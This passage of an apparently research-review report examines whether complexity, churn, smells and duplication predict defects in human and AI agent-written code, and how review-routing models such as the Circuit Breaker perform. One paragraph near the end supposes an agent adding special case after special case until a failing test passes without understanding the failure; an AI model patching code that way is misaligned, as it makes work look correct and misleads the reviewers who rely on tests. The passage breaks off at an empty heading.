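SZZ assigns blame line by line, and a 1,000-line change has a hundred times as many lines that an unrelated fix could touch as a 10-line change. Some of the apparent risk of large changes may therefore come from the labelling method, whereas random labelling errors would only make every indicator look weaker than it is. The telephone switching system is an exception because its engineers investigated each failed update and identified the responsible change themselves.

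### Complexity and length

In *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (2006), Nagappan, Ball and Zeller studied five Microsoft systems and found that the parts that failed after release tended to have higher complexity scores. However, no single set of complexity measures was the best predictor in all five.

The main objection, which underlies premise 1, is that complexity mostly reflects length. The invented table below, covering 100 complex and 100 simple functions, shows how length alone can link complexity with bugs.

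| | Complex functions with a bug | Simple functions with a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Long functions | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Short functions | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All functions | 25 of 100 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

In the bottom row, complex functions are two and a half times as likely to have a bug as simple ones. But complexity makes no difference within either the long or the short group. Complex functions have bugs more often overall only because most of them are long, so a team that already knew each function's length would learn nothing more about its risk of bugs from its complexity. If the long functions are six times as long as the short ones, reviewing them will find no more bugs per line than reviewing the short ones.

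El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested whether real code behaves like this. They studied 174 classes (a class bundles data with the functions that use it) from a C++ telecommunications framework. The developers had traced failures reported by users to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. One measure was WMC, which here adds up the cyclomatic complexity of all the functions in a class.

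When WMC was the only predictor, a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that a class was faulty by 1.74. Once El Emam and colleagues added lines of code to the model, the multiplier for WMC fell to 0.80, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, or no effect. Lines of code still had a clear effect, with a multiplier of 2.37. Every other measure they tested this way, including counts of the other classes that a class depends on, also lost its statistically significant effect. They concluded that earlier studies might have shown little more than that larger classes have more faults.

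The sample was small for separating the effect of complexity from that of length. WMC and length had a rank correlation of 0.88, so there were few of the classes that could separate them, which are those that are long but simple or short but complex. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest effect of complexity. A total for a whole class is also bound to track length more closely than a single function's score does, and a review trigger could use either.

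Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"*, objected to the logic of the test. A confounder has to come causally before the thing it confounds, as age comes before both grey hair and heart disease. Size does not come before complexity in this way. When a programmer adds ten `if` statements to a function, the function becomes longer because it has become more complex. Holding length fixed then removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Evanco also warned that adding size to a model can make it internally inconsistent.

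Evanco has a point about whether complexity causes bugs, but a metric can be a useful trigger without causing them. It does have to add information to the line count, which the team already has. If complexity doesn't help predict defects once length is known, the team can use length instead, whichever of the two came first.

Later work has not settled the dispute. According to *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021), Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect of size in six open-source systems in 2014, but used a weak statistical test. Tahir and colleagues examined 23 systems with a newer method, which splits the link between a measure and defects into a part that runs through size and a part that remains when size is fixed. They call the results mixed. Size had a fairly consistent effect for only one measure, the number of other classes that a class is coupled to,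 and in only 13 of the 23 systems.

Their rule for counting makes the results look more mixed than they are. They counted size as carrying the link only if a significant part of the link also remained with size fixed. In the open-source project Xerces, 87% of the link between WMC and the number of defects ran through size, and the remainder was not significant. In another project, Mylyn, practically all of the link between WMC and having a defect did. Tahir and colleagues recorded both as cases without the effect. Yet both are what El Emam and colleagues found: WMC predicts defects until length enters the model, and then it doesn't. (Researchers do not all calculate WMC in the same way, and some simply count functions, so the comparison is a loose one.)

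Other researchers have tried removing the influence of code size from the metrics before using them to predict defects. The procedure is fairly elaborate, and the gain is small. *Causally Remove Negative Confound Effects of Size Metric for Software Defect Prediction* reports that it raised F1, a combined score for precision and recall, by an average of 3.1% across eight data sets.

Mockus and colleagues gave teams at Meta a spreadsheet of about twenty measurements to help them choose which files to improve. The stated purpose of the cyclomatic complexity column was to gauge file size, with a note that the two are highly correlated.

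### What the code looks like and what has happened to it

Researchers have often compared indicators from a file's version history with indicators from the text of its code, and history usually wins.

Rahman and Devanbu (2013), in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better*, compared code metrics with measures of change history over 85 releases of 12 large open-source projects. They found that the history measures predicted defects better, partly because code metrics hardly change from one release to the next. A file with a complexity of 300 this year will probably have about 300 next year, so a model built on complexity keeps flagging the same files. It catches files that break repeatedly but misses bugs that turn up somewhere new. History measures change as people work on the code, so a file ranks higher if five people edited it last week and lower if nobody has touched it for two years.

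*Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020) repeated the comparison between code and history measurements on 700 GitHub projects with 722,471 commits. One set of models used 45 measurements of the code, including average, maximum and total cyclomatic complexity, and another used 18 measurements of its history. The best models built on history had a median AUC of 0.95 and caught 98% of the defective items. The best built on code had a median AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing, and caught 44%.

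This result agrees in direction with earlier work, including that of Graves and colleagues on telephone switches, but the size of the gap deserves more caution. The AUC of 0.95 is far above the 0.73 that Kamei and colleagues got from similar measurements, and the difference may reflect how the studies set up the task as much as how well history predicts bugs. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) found a much smaller benefit when they added a history measure to measurements of the code instead of replacing them. Including the number of modified lines gave their models a small but statistically significant improvement.

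Majumder and colleagues also found that the importance of individual measures is unstable. A measure that ranks highest in a handful of projects may rank low across hundreds. A team that wants to copy a threshold or a set of weights from another study should therefore first check them against its own bug records.

History is also more practical to measure. Majumder and colleagues needed the equivalent of 500 days on a single processor to measure the code, but about a tenth of that or less to collect the history. History measures work the same way for every programming language, whereas a complexity tool needs support for each one.

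### Smells

The evidence for smells as predictors of defects is weak so far, and much of it is confounded by code size, as it is for complexity. Smells could in principle predict defects better than complexity does, because they describe specific design faults instead of counting branches.

For *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013), Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six developers to maintain four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. A tool recorded how long each developer spent on each file. After adjusting for file size and the number of changes, the researchers found that none of the 12 smells they examined was significantly associated with extra effort. Mockus and colleagues base their warning that better smell scores may save no effort on this study.

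In *Some Code Smells Have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (2014), Hall, Zhang and colleagues examined five smells in three open-source systems. The direction of the effect varied. Data Clumps, which are groups of variables that repeatedly appear together, were associated with more faults in one system and fewer in the other two. A review trigger based on that smell would therefore have misled reviewers in two of the three systems.

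The most favourable figures come from CodeScene. *Code Red* (2022), by Tornhill and Borg, compared files in 39 commercial codebases and found 15 times as many defects in files with the worst Code Health as in healthy ones. A gap that wide is useful to a team choosing which old files to clean up. It is a weak test of premise 1, though, because several of the smells that lower Code Health, such as Large Method, partly measure length. A better test would compare healthy and unhealthy files of the same size. Tornhill and Borg also both work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

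Mockus and colleagues also think a team should start with code that people change often and that has caused outages, and that smelly code hardly anyone touches can wait. A real smell in a file that rarely changes may do no harm for years.

### Clones

In *Clones: What Is That Smell?*, a study of four open-source projects, Rahman, Bird and Devanbu found that most bugs had no significant association with cloned code, despite its bad reputation, and that cloned code might even be less prone to defects than the rest. One possible reason is that code people choose to copy has often been in use for a while and already works.

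Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), but they asked a narrower question. They looked for copies of code that no longer matched and asked the developers whether the differences were intentional. About half of the unintentional differences were faults.

The two findings are compatible. Most clones are harmless, but when someone has updated only one copy, the clone is a good place to look for a bug. A duplication percentage doesn't distinguish these cases. A better trigger would fire when a change edits one copy of some code but not another. It would not fire on Change A itself, but it would fire on a later change that corrected the date handling in only one of the two files.

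### Whether simplifying code prevents faults

If complexity causes faults, reducing it should prevent some of them. Mockus and colleagues provide a rare test of this at Meta. Over six months, teams in one part of the company made more than 1,000 changes to clean up old code. Some changes aimed to reduce cyclomatic complexity, while others removed dead code, split up large classes, or rearranged dependencies between components. The researchers compared the three months before the work with the three months after.

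In the 789 files that teams had tackled for their complexity, the complexity score fell by 26% on average. The median time to write a change to these files fell by 77%. Changes to them also caused fewer outages. The period before the work contained 72% of the harmless changes but 80% of the outage-causing ones, which means that the odds of a change causing an outage fell by about 36%. (The paper gives the fall as 55%, but that does not follow from its own odds ratio of 1.55.)

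These results are encouraging for cleaning up code, but it isn't clear that lower complexity produced them. Removing dead code reduced complexity by only 7%, yet outages fell further than they did after the work aimed at complexity. If the complexity score were what mattered, the work aimed at complexity should have reduced outages more. The "complexity" label also covered varied work, such as moving code to a more suitable place and grouping functions more intuitively, and some of it could help people avoid mistakes without lowering the score much.

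The study had no comparison group for outages, so other explanations are possible. Teams tend to clean up files that have recently caused trouble, and a file that has just had an unusually bad quarter will often have a better one next, even if nobody changes it. The engineers had also just spent months reading this code, and may have made fewer mistakes because they now understood it.

Mockus and colleagues cite an older case with a similar ambiguity. Engineers rewrote 30,000 lines of a communications system, which nearly eliminated the defects that users reported and made each later change 11% cheaper. The rewrite also halved the number of lines, so the benefit may have come from a better design or from having less code.

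### A verdict on each indicator

Premise 1 holds reasonably well for history and for how widely a change spreads. It mostly fails for complexity, and it has little support for smells and duplication. None of the studies above tested cognitive complexity, though it too can only go up as a function gains branches.

| Indicator | Does it predict defects in human-written code beyond what size tells? |
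|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | Little or not at all in most direct tests. A line count does nearly the same job. |
| Cognitive complexity | Untested in these studies. |
| Duplication | Not as a percentage. A change that updates only one of several copies is a better warning. |
| Churn within one change | Larger changes cause more defects each, but churn is itself a measure of size, and ranking by overall risk can find fewer defects per line read than random order. |
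| Churn and other history of a file | Yes. This has the best support, though estimates of its strength vary widely. |
| Number of files touched | Yes, in most of the projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, but it misses harmful changes to a single file. |
| Individual smells | Weakly, and in different directions in different systems. |
| Code Health | Low-scoring files have many more defects, but the comparison does not separate the score from file size. |

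## Whether the scores carry over to agent-written code

Even if agents write code with worse scores than people do, the scores might not help a reviewer choose which agent changes to read. Suppose human functions have an average complexity of 5 and agents' functions an average of 12. If agents' buggy and sound functions both average 12, complexity separates agents' code from people's but doesn't help the reviewer find the buggy agent changes. Conversely, the scores could be useful even if agents and people have the same average, if agents' worst-scoring changes cause most of the problems. Premise 2 depends on the link between scores and bugs among agents' own changes, but most of the research so far has compared agents' average scores with people's.

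### Agents extending their own code

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, shows in detail how agents' code changes as they build on it. It has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch to meet a specification. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code. It keeps the files but not the conversation, so it has to infer the reasons for its earlier choices from the code alone.

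In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, and the tests stay hidden, so the agent has to choose a design itself and work with it at later checkpoints.

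To score structural erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few functions, the benchmark gives each function *f* a mass that combines its cyclomatic complexity (*CC*) with its lines of source code (*SLOC*):

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √*SLOC*(*f*)

Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions.

Suppose each of the 40 functions in the invoice file has 15 lines and a complexity of 3. Each then has a mass of 3 × √15, or about 11.6, for a total of about 465. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is zero. Change A's spreadsheet function, with 60 lines and a complexity of 12, has a mass of 12 × √60, or about 93. Adding it raises the file's erosion to 93/(465 + 93), or about 0.17. Change B, which deletes the permission check, leaves erosion at zero.

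The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, and a clone detector finds the duplicates. If a 100-line program has 20 wasteful lines and 15 duplicated lines, with 5 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 30/100, or 0.3.

The study tested 15 models, all on Python. Four were from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Sonnet 4.6) and six from OpenAI (GPT 5.2 Codex, 5.3 Codex, 5.3 Spark, 5.4, 5.4 Mini and 5.5). The others were Cursor's Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start to 23.7 at the end.

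In one run, Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that had a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. Much of the growth came from seven command-line options. The model wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each option, when one shared helper would have been enough.

No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make the program fail every later checkpoint. The table gives average scores for two families of models and for 473 human-run Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured for comparison.

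| | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

Both scores improved by about a third from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5 but got slightly worse over three versions of Claude Opus. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the table gives no reason to assume that a newer model's code will score better. A fixed threshold would also flag very different amounts of code depending on which model a team uses.

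### How far agents differ from people

Across all the models, agents' code was on average 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human projects. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects with enough history to judge, less often than in the agent runs. The gap was much smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of human projects and 75.5% of agent runs.

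These comparisons involve different programs, because no human programmers attempted the 36 problems. The agents wrote new programs in at most eight steps, while the human projects include established frameworks with up to two million lines. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code, but each agent step adds a new feature, whereas a step in a human project is the interval between two sampled commits, which could cover a day's work or a year's. The verbosity rules may also favour people somewhat, because the researchers wrote them partly to catch habits they had seen in agents.

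A simple instruction also removes much of the gap. Orlanski and colleagues gave three of the OpenAI models an "anti-slop" prompt telling them to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. Depending on the model, average erosion fell by 34% to 58% and average verbosity by 28% to 36%. (The paper's abstract puts both reductions at up to a third, which understates the effect on erosion.) With this prompt, GPT 5.5 scored 0.21 on both measures, which is well below the human average for erosion and close to it for verbosity. The scores started lower with the prompt, but in most cases they still worsened from checkpoint to checkpoint.

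The code with lower, better scores was no more correct, so a reviewer would have been wrong to take those scores as a sign of fewer bugs. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5 solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29 and GPT 5.4 solved 18 instead of 21, while GPT 5.3 Codex solved 22 either way. These numbers are small, and runs vary, so the prompt may not have caused the drop.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

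He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied real projects instead of test problems. They identified 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by the configuration files its users add. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not visibly adopted it, then compared how the two groups changed over the same months to remove trends that affected both.

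After adoption, the total cognitive complexity of a project's code was about 42% higher than expected from the comparison projects. (The 42% is from the paper's results table; its discussion gives 25%.) SonarQube warnings rose by 30%. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant. The projects also added code faster, but only for about two months, while the extra complexity and warnings persisted.

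Much of this was probably due to having more code. When a further analysis accounted for codebase size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. He and colleagues conclude that projects using Cursor may not produce more warnings than other projects growing at the same speed. The remaining 9% increase in complexity suggests that code written with Cursor branches somewhat more than other code of the same length.

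The increase in complexity was larger in projects where Cursor users had written at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor was the cause. But most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent became the default mode only in February 2025. The study therefore covers both agent work and more closely supervised AI assistance. It also measured whole projects, so it can't show whether the more complex changes were the ones that went wrong.

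He et al. found that projects whose complexity or warnings had risen tended to add less code the following month. This is some evidence that the scores matter for maintenance, but the analysis pooled projects with and without Cursor and did not count bugs.

### Individual changes by agents and people

A trigger works on individual changes, which several researchers have measured directly. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) examined 4,762 agent-written changes to popular Python projects that maintainers had accepted or rejected without discussion. They measured each project's cyclomatic complexity before and after the change. It rose in 37% of cases, fell in 3% and stayed the same in 60%.

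This alone doesn't show that agents write needlessly complex code, because most new features need new branches. Hasan and colleagues had no human changes for comparison, so human-written changes might have shown the same pattern. Codex also wrote 96% of the changes, so the results are weak evidence about other agents.

The closest comparison between agents and people concerns infrastructure code, the files that define which servers, networks and storage a cloud provider sets up. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, paired each agent change with the human change closest to it in time in the same project, at most 90 days apart. In the 2,645 pairs analysed, 10.4% of the agent changes and 10.3% of the human ones introduced at least one smell. The odds were almost equal, with a plausible range from 17% lower for agents than for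 humans to 25% higher.

The smells in this study are signs of waste or poor organisation, such as oversized servers or too many resources in one file. They are not the usual code smells, so agents and people may still differ in how often they produce those. The researchers also counted changes as "human" when they found no trace of an agent, so some of those changes probably had AI help.

In the same data, whether a change introduced a smell depended far more on its purpose than on who wrote it. When creating new infrastructure, 39.4% of agent changes and 39.8% of human changes introduced a smell, compared with only 0.9% of agent changes and 2.7% of human changes when modifying existing settings. A smell trigger would therefore mostly flag new infrastructure for review, whether an agent or a human wrote it.

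The difference is similarly weak for tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 Java changes that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one. Changes with agent involvement seemed to add slightly fewer test smells when they added tests and slightly more when they modified existing tests. Both differences were borderline, and neither appeared in the analysis of individual tests.

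Milanese and colleagues also show that combining projects can make a comparison misleading. Across all projects, agent-supported and human changes edited tests almost equally often (60.1% against 59.4%). Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of editing tests were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported changes. This may be because agents are more common in projects where people rarely edit tests. The comparison of SlopCodeBench programs with human projects could have the same problem, while the pairing by Barrak and colleagues largely avoids it.

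Whether agent changes are larger and spread across more files than human ones depends on the sample. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent changes with 5,081 merged human ones and found that the human changes were larger, touched more files and deleted more lines. In the infrastructure data, agent changes were about four times as large as human ones, with medians of 247 to 302 lines against 71. A churn limit based on a team's human changes might therefore flag too few agent changes in one kind of project and too many in another.

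### How long agents' code lasts

If agents' code were much buggier than people's, developers should have to change it sooner. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this in *Will It Survive?* by recording when a later commit first altered or deleted each of 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged changes in 215 projects. Every line had at least five months in which this could happen.

By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. Among lines not yet modified, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be modified at any given time than a human line in the same project, though there was no difference in the first two weeks. These figures weight every change equally, regardless of length. When Rahman and colleagues weighted every line equally instead, a few huge changes dominated, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

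The agents' advantage in how long code lasted came mainly from GitHub Copilot and Codex. Over the whole period, code from Devin lasted about as long as human code. Cursor and Claude Code contributed only 44 and 31 changes, too few to judge.

Code can survive because it is sound or because nobody has noticed its bugs yet, so Rahman and colleagues also used keywords in commit messages to identify why developers modified the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' lines and 32.5% of those that modified human lines, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. The study counts reverts as modifications, so its figures don't show how often teams completely undid an agent's work.

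*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from about 110,000 changes, finding that agents' contributions were associated with more churn over time than human-written code. The choice of projects may explain part of the conflict. Popescu and colleagues included many projects with few stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), where most agent work takes place. Rahman and colleagues kept only projects with signs of organised development, such as a licence, published releases and at least two contributors, and compared agents with people within each project. A team with an established codebase and regular reviews is probably more like the projects in Rahman and colleagues' sample.

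Neither result shows whether scores can identify the agents' bad changes. Agent-written code could last as long as human-written code on average whether its most complex functions failed very often or complexity was unrelated to which functions failed.

### Whether a bad score marks a bad agent change

Premise 2 depends on a link between complexity, duplication or smell scores and later bugs in agent-written changes. None of the studies above tests that link, although three come close.

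In the first study, SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues checked whether the state of an agent's code at one checkpoint predicted how it did at the next. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with tests passed at the next checkpoint | Correlation with cost of the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |
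| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Average complexity | −0.046 | 0.218 |
| Share of cloned lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |

Erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next set of tests. Line count correlated more strongly than every complexity measure, but it accounted for less than 5% of the variation (0.212² is about 0.045). Orlanski and colleagues also tried other thresholds and ways of counting size in the erosion formula. The best version reached a correlation of −0.136, still weaker than that of line count.

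Even the correlation with length may arise partly because programs are longer and agents pass fewer tests at later checkpoints of a problem. The table also relates the measures to the agent's next piece of work, whereas a review trigger has to judge the change that has just arrived. Still, if complexity strongly predicted problems in agents' code, the table would probably show some sign of it. The measures predict cost better, so they may help estimate how much work the next change will take an agent.

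Hasan and colleagues also compared the undiscussed changes that maintainers accepted with those they rejected, and found no consistent link between acceptance and complexity. For Claude Code, accepted changes raised complexity more often than rejected ones (60% against 29%), while for Codex the reverse was true. The Claude Code sample was tiny, so its percentages mean little.

Warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style, did slightly better. Among Codex's changes, 46.6% of the rejected ones increased the number of warnings, compared with 29.8% of the accepted ones. But maintainers rejected only about 196 of Codex's 4,557 changes. A trigger that flagged every increase in warnings would have picked out roughly 1,390 changes, of which about 91, or 6.6%, were rejected, compared with 4.3% of all Codex's changes. Rejection also doesn't reliably indicate a bug,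 since a maintainer may reject a sound change that the project doesn't need.

Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files touched by agents would need another edit. A simple model that used only a file's size and how many times it had changed in the previous three months reached an AUC of 0.78. Models that used the words in the code reached about 0.70. Similarly, in human-written code, history predicts bugs better than the text of the code does. But the model predicted edits of any kind, and developers later edited about 80% of the files, often to add features. A file that changes often will get more edits whether or not the agent made a mistake in it.

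There is even less evidence on the size and spread of changes. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest that agent changes that touch many files or delete a lot of code may deserve closer review, but say that further work is needed to connect those patterns to actual risks.

### Flagging changes by where they land

A team could also score the code that an agent is about to edit, and send any change to a file that already scores badly to a reviewer. This relies on a different assumption, that agents make more mistakes when they edit messy code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* tests it with the 5,000 programming-contest solutions described earlier, half of which met CodeScene's standard for healthy code (a Code Health of 9 or more). Borg and three colleagues asked AI models to make each program cleaner without changing its behaviour, then ran the program's tests to see whether the model had broken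 it.

Five mid-sized models broke the unhealthy programs significantly more often than the healthy ones. The most reliable of them, Qwen3-Coder, broke 28% of the unhealthy programs and 19% of the healthy ones. The least reliable, Granite, broke 63% of the unhealthy programs and 54% of the healthy ones.

For stronger systems, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 16% of the unhealthy programs and 13% of the healthy ones. Claude Code, the only coding agent in the study, broke 5.2% and 3.8%, respectively. These two systems worked on only 1,000 programs, so the study could have missed a real difference. Claude Code also made mostly cautious edits, such as renaming variables and tidying the layout, which are hard to get wrong in any code.

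Length can't explain much of the difference between the study's two groups, because all the programs had between 60 and 120 lines. This answers one objection to earlier work on Code Health, that unhealthy files may simply be longer. Code Health also predicted breakage better than line count did, though length was unlikely to matter much over such a narrow range.

Even where the link was clear, it was too weak to save much reviewing. The researchers' models for predicting breakage had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57. With either Qwen3-Coder or Claude Code, a team that reviewed every edit to an unhealthy program would have read half of the edits. It would have seen 59% of Qwen3-Coder's broken edits and 58% of Claude Code's (26 of 45). A random half would have included about 50%.

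The researchers also identified these breakages through failing tests, so the tests had already caught all of them. A human reviewer is most useful for mistakes the tests miss, and the study can't show whether unhealthy code leads to more of those. Contest programs are also an unusual sample, because people write them quickly and rarely maintain them. For ordinary projects, a file's history of bugs is still a better reason than its score to look closely at changes to it.

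### Why the link could weaken

In human-written code, a bad score can go with bugs because complicated code confuses people. A programmer reading a function with fifteen branches may lose track of one, especially when tired. An agent doesn't get tired and can reread the whole function whenever it needs to. The small difference between healthy and unhealthy code for Claude Code fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. However, an agent may start a new session with no memory of why it wrote the code as it did in an earlier one, so a confusing design may be a problem for agents too.

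Bad scores can also go with bugs because both have the same cause. A programmer in a hurry may copy a block of code instead of writing a shared function, and also forget to handle an empty list. The copied block is a sign of the hurry that led to the second mistake. An agent may leave no such sign. If it misreads a rule about who may see an invoice, it can put the wrong rule into a short, well-named function with no smells.

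There is some evidence that neater code is not always safer. Orlanski and colleagues cite a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, in which total complexity could be lower even as vulnerabilities increased. A paper by He and colleagues also leaves open whether complexity measures designed for human code are a fair test of AI-generated code, some of which may be hard to read but easy for a machine to verify.

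The link could hold in agent-written code for a reason specific to agents. An agent that doesn't understand why a test fails may add one special case after another until the test passes. The extra branches would then be a sign that the agent hadn't understood the failure. If so, a rise in complexity during a small bug fix might be a better warning than the same rise in a new feature, where extra branches are normal. None of these studies tested that idea.

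A company with good incident records could test directly whether the scores predict incidents in agent-written code. It would collect a year of agents' changes, trace each incident to the change that caused it, and compare changes of similar size to see whether those with high complexity or new smells caused more incidents. It would have to repeat the test after switching models, because a complexity score that is unusual for one model may be normal for the next.

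## Systems that use such scores to route changes to reviewers

Two groups have run large-scale tests of premise 3, that a score can pick out the right changes at submission. Dao and colleagues used public agent-written changes on GitHub, where they could see how much discussion each change drew. Engineers at Meta used diffs from their own company, which traces each serious production failure to the diff that caused it.

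### The Circuit Breaker

Dao and colleagues trained the Circuit Breaker on 33,707 agent-written changes from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. Codex wrote about two thirds of the changes. The model's inputs include the lines added and deleted, the number of files touched, the entropy of the edits, the file types, the programming language, the name of the agent and the length of the description. They also include whether the description contains a plan, which the researchers detected by searching for phrases such as "plan:" and "steps:". The researchers do not list cyclomatic complexity, duplication or smells among the inputs. They report that complexity predicts review effort, but by complexity they mean the size and spread of the change.

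The researchers added up the reviews and comments on each change, including those from bots, and labeled the fifth of changes with the highest totals as costly. Leaving out the bots' messages altered only about 1% of the labels. The researchers then trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, on the earliest 80% of the changes and tested it on the latest 20%. This test gave the AUC of 0.96 and the recall of 69% for a team that reads the top fifth of the ranking.

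Ranking changes by size alone does nearly as well in that test, but much worse on projects that were not in the training data.

| Test changes | AUC of the full model | AUC of size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 20% of changes | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Changes from unseen projects | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The model's inputs other than size help most when changes are similar in size. Among changes of 124 to 324 lines, 50% of the fifth ranked highest by the full model were costly, compared with 33% of the largest fifth.

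The full model may do worse on unseen projects because it fitted patterns specific to the projects it was trained on. But ranking by size involves no training, so its fall from 0.93 to 0.65 must come from the changes themselves. In the unseen projects, size is much less effective at separating changes that need a lot of review effort from those that need little.

One likely reason is that the full sample contained many easy cases. About 28% of the changes, nearly all of them written by Codex, merged within a minute, which left hardly any time for comments. Their median size was 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the rest. Some of the high AUC therefore probably comes from recognising changes that nobody was going to discuss, which is little help to a team that reviews everything.

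The model had no inputs that indicate what a reviewer will ask for, so it missed the small changes that later stalled over subjective feedback. Dao and colleagues think catching such cases requires watching how the agent behaves during the review.

They recommend flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting those that arrive without a plan. They acknowledge that rejecting changes based on size may penalise large restructurings that a project needs, and they suggest exceptions for changes linked to a known issue.

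### Review effort is a different target from bugs

Even a perfect Circuit Breaker would predict only how much people and bots write about a change. A change with a serious bug counts as low-effort if the reviewer misses the bug and approves without comment. A long discussion can make a change count as high-effort even if the agent fixed every bug the reviewer found before the merge, or if there was no bug and the dispute was about naming.

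Change B, which deletes the permission check, would almost certainly count as low-effort to review, because a careless reviewer would approve it without comment and a careful one would need only one comment to stop it. The model would also be very unlikely to flag it. About 1,700 changes in the test set had fewer than 51 lines. Among the fifth of these that the model ranked highest, only about 12 of 340 were high-effort. A trigger applied to changes of all sizes will rarely select ones this small.

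When a change is predicted to need a lot of review effort, maintainers could ask an agent to split it before anyone starts reading, or give it to someone who has a free afternoon. But the changes likely to take the most time to review may not be the ones where closer reading would prevent the most harm.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, found that even review effort is hard to predict. They used the same public collection of changes but included human-written ones, and gave their models similar facts about size, spread, description and project. The models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% in time to merge. Their predictions of merge time were off by 24 hours on average. The researchers attribute much of the remaining variation to factors outside the change, such as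 reviewer availability, how long automated checks take and how a team likes to work.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they predicted different things. Dao and colleagues predicted whether a change would land in the top fifth, while Pansuriya and colleagues predicted how many comments or hours it would take. A 2,000-line change will probably draw more comments than a 10-line one, but it is hard to guess whether it will draw five or fifty. A few very long discussions can also cause large errors in predicted counts while barely affecting a ranking. Pansuriya and colleagues also counted comments only where they could reliably link the discussion to the change, which may have removed many of the easy cases that nobody discussed. A team could reasonably use such a score to sort its review queue, but not to plan reviewers' hours.

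The same study shows that a weak model can have a high F1 score. Its best model for predicting whether maintainers would accept a change had an F1 of 0.958. But maintainers accepted about 92% of the changes, so always predicting acceptance would give 100% recall, 92% precision and an F1 of 0.957. The model's AUC was 0.68, and a similar model's fell to 0.61 in a sample with equal numbers of human and agent changes. The lengths of the description and title were among the most useful inputs, ahead of most measures of the edits themselves. Pansuriya and colleagues conclude that maintainers should use such models for advice and make the decisions themselves.

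### Meta's Diff Risk Score

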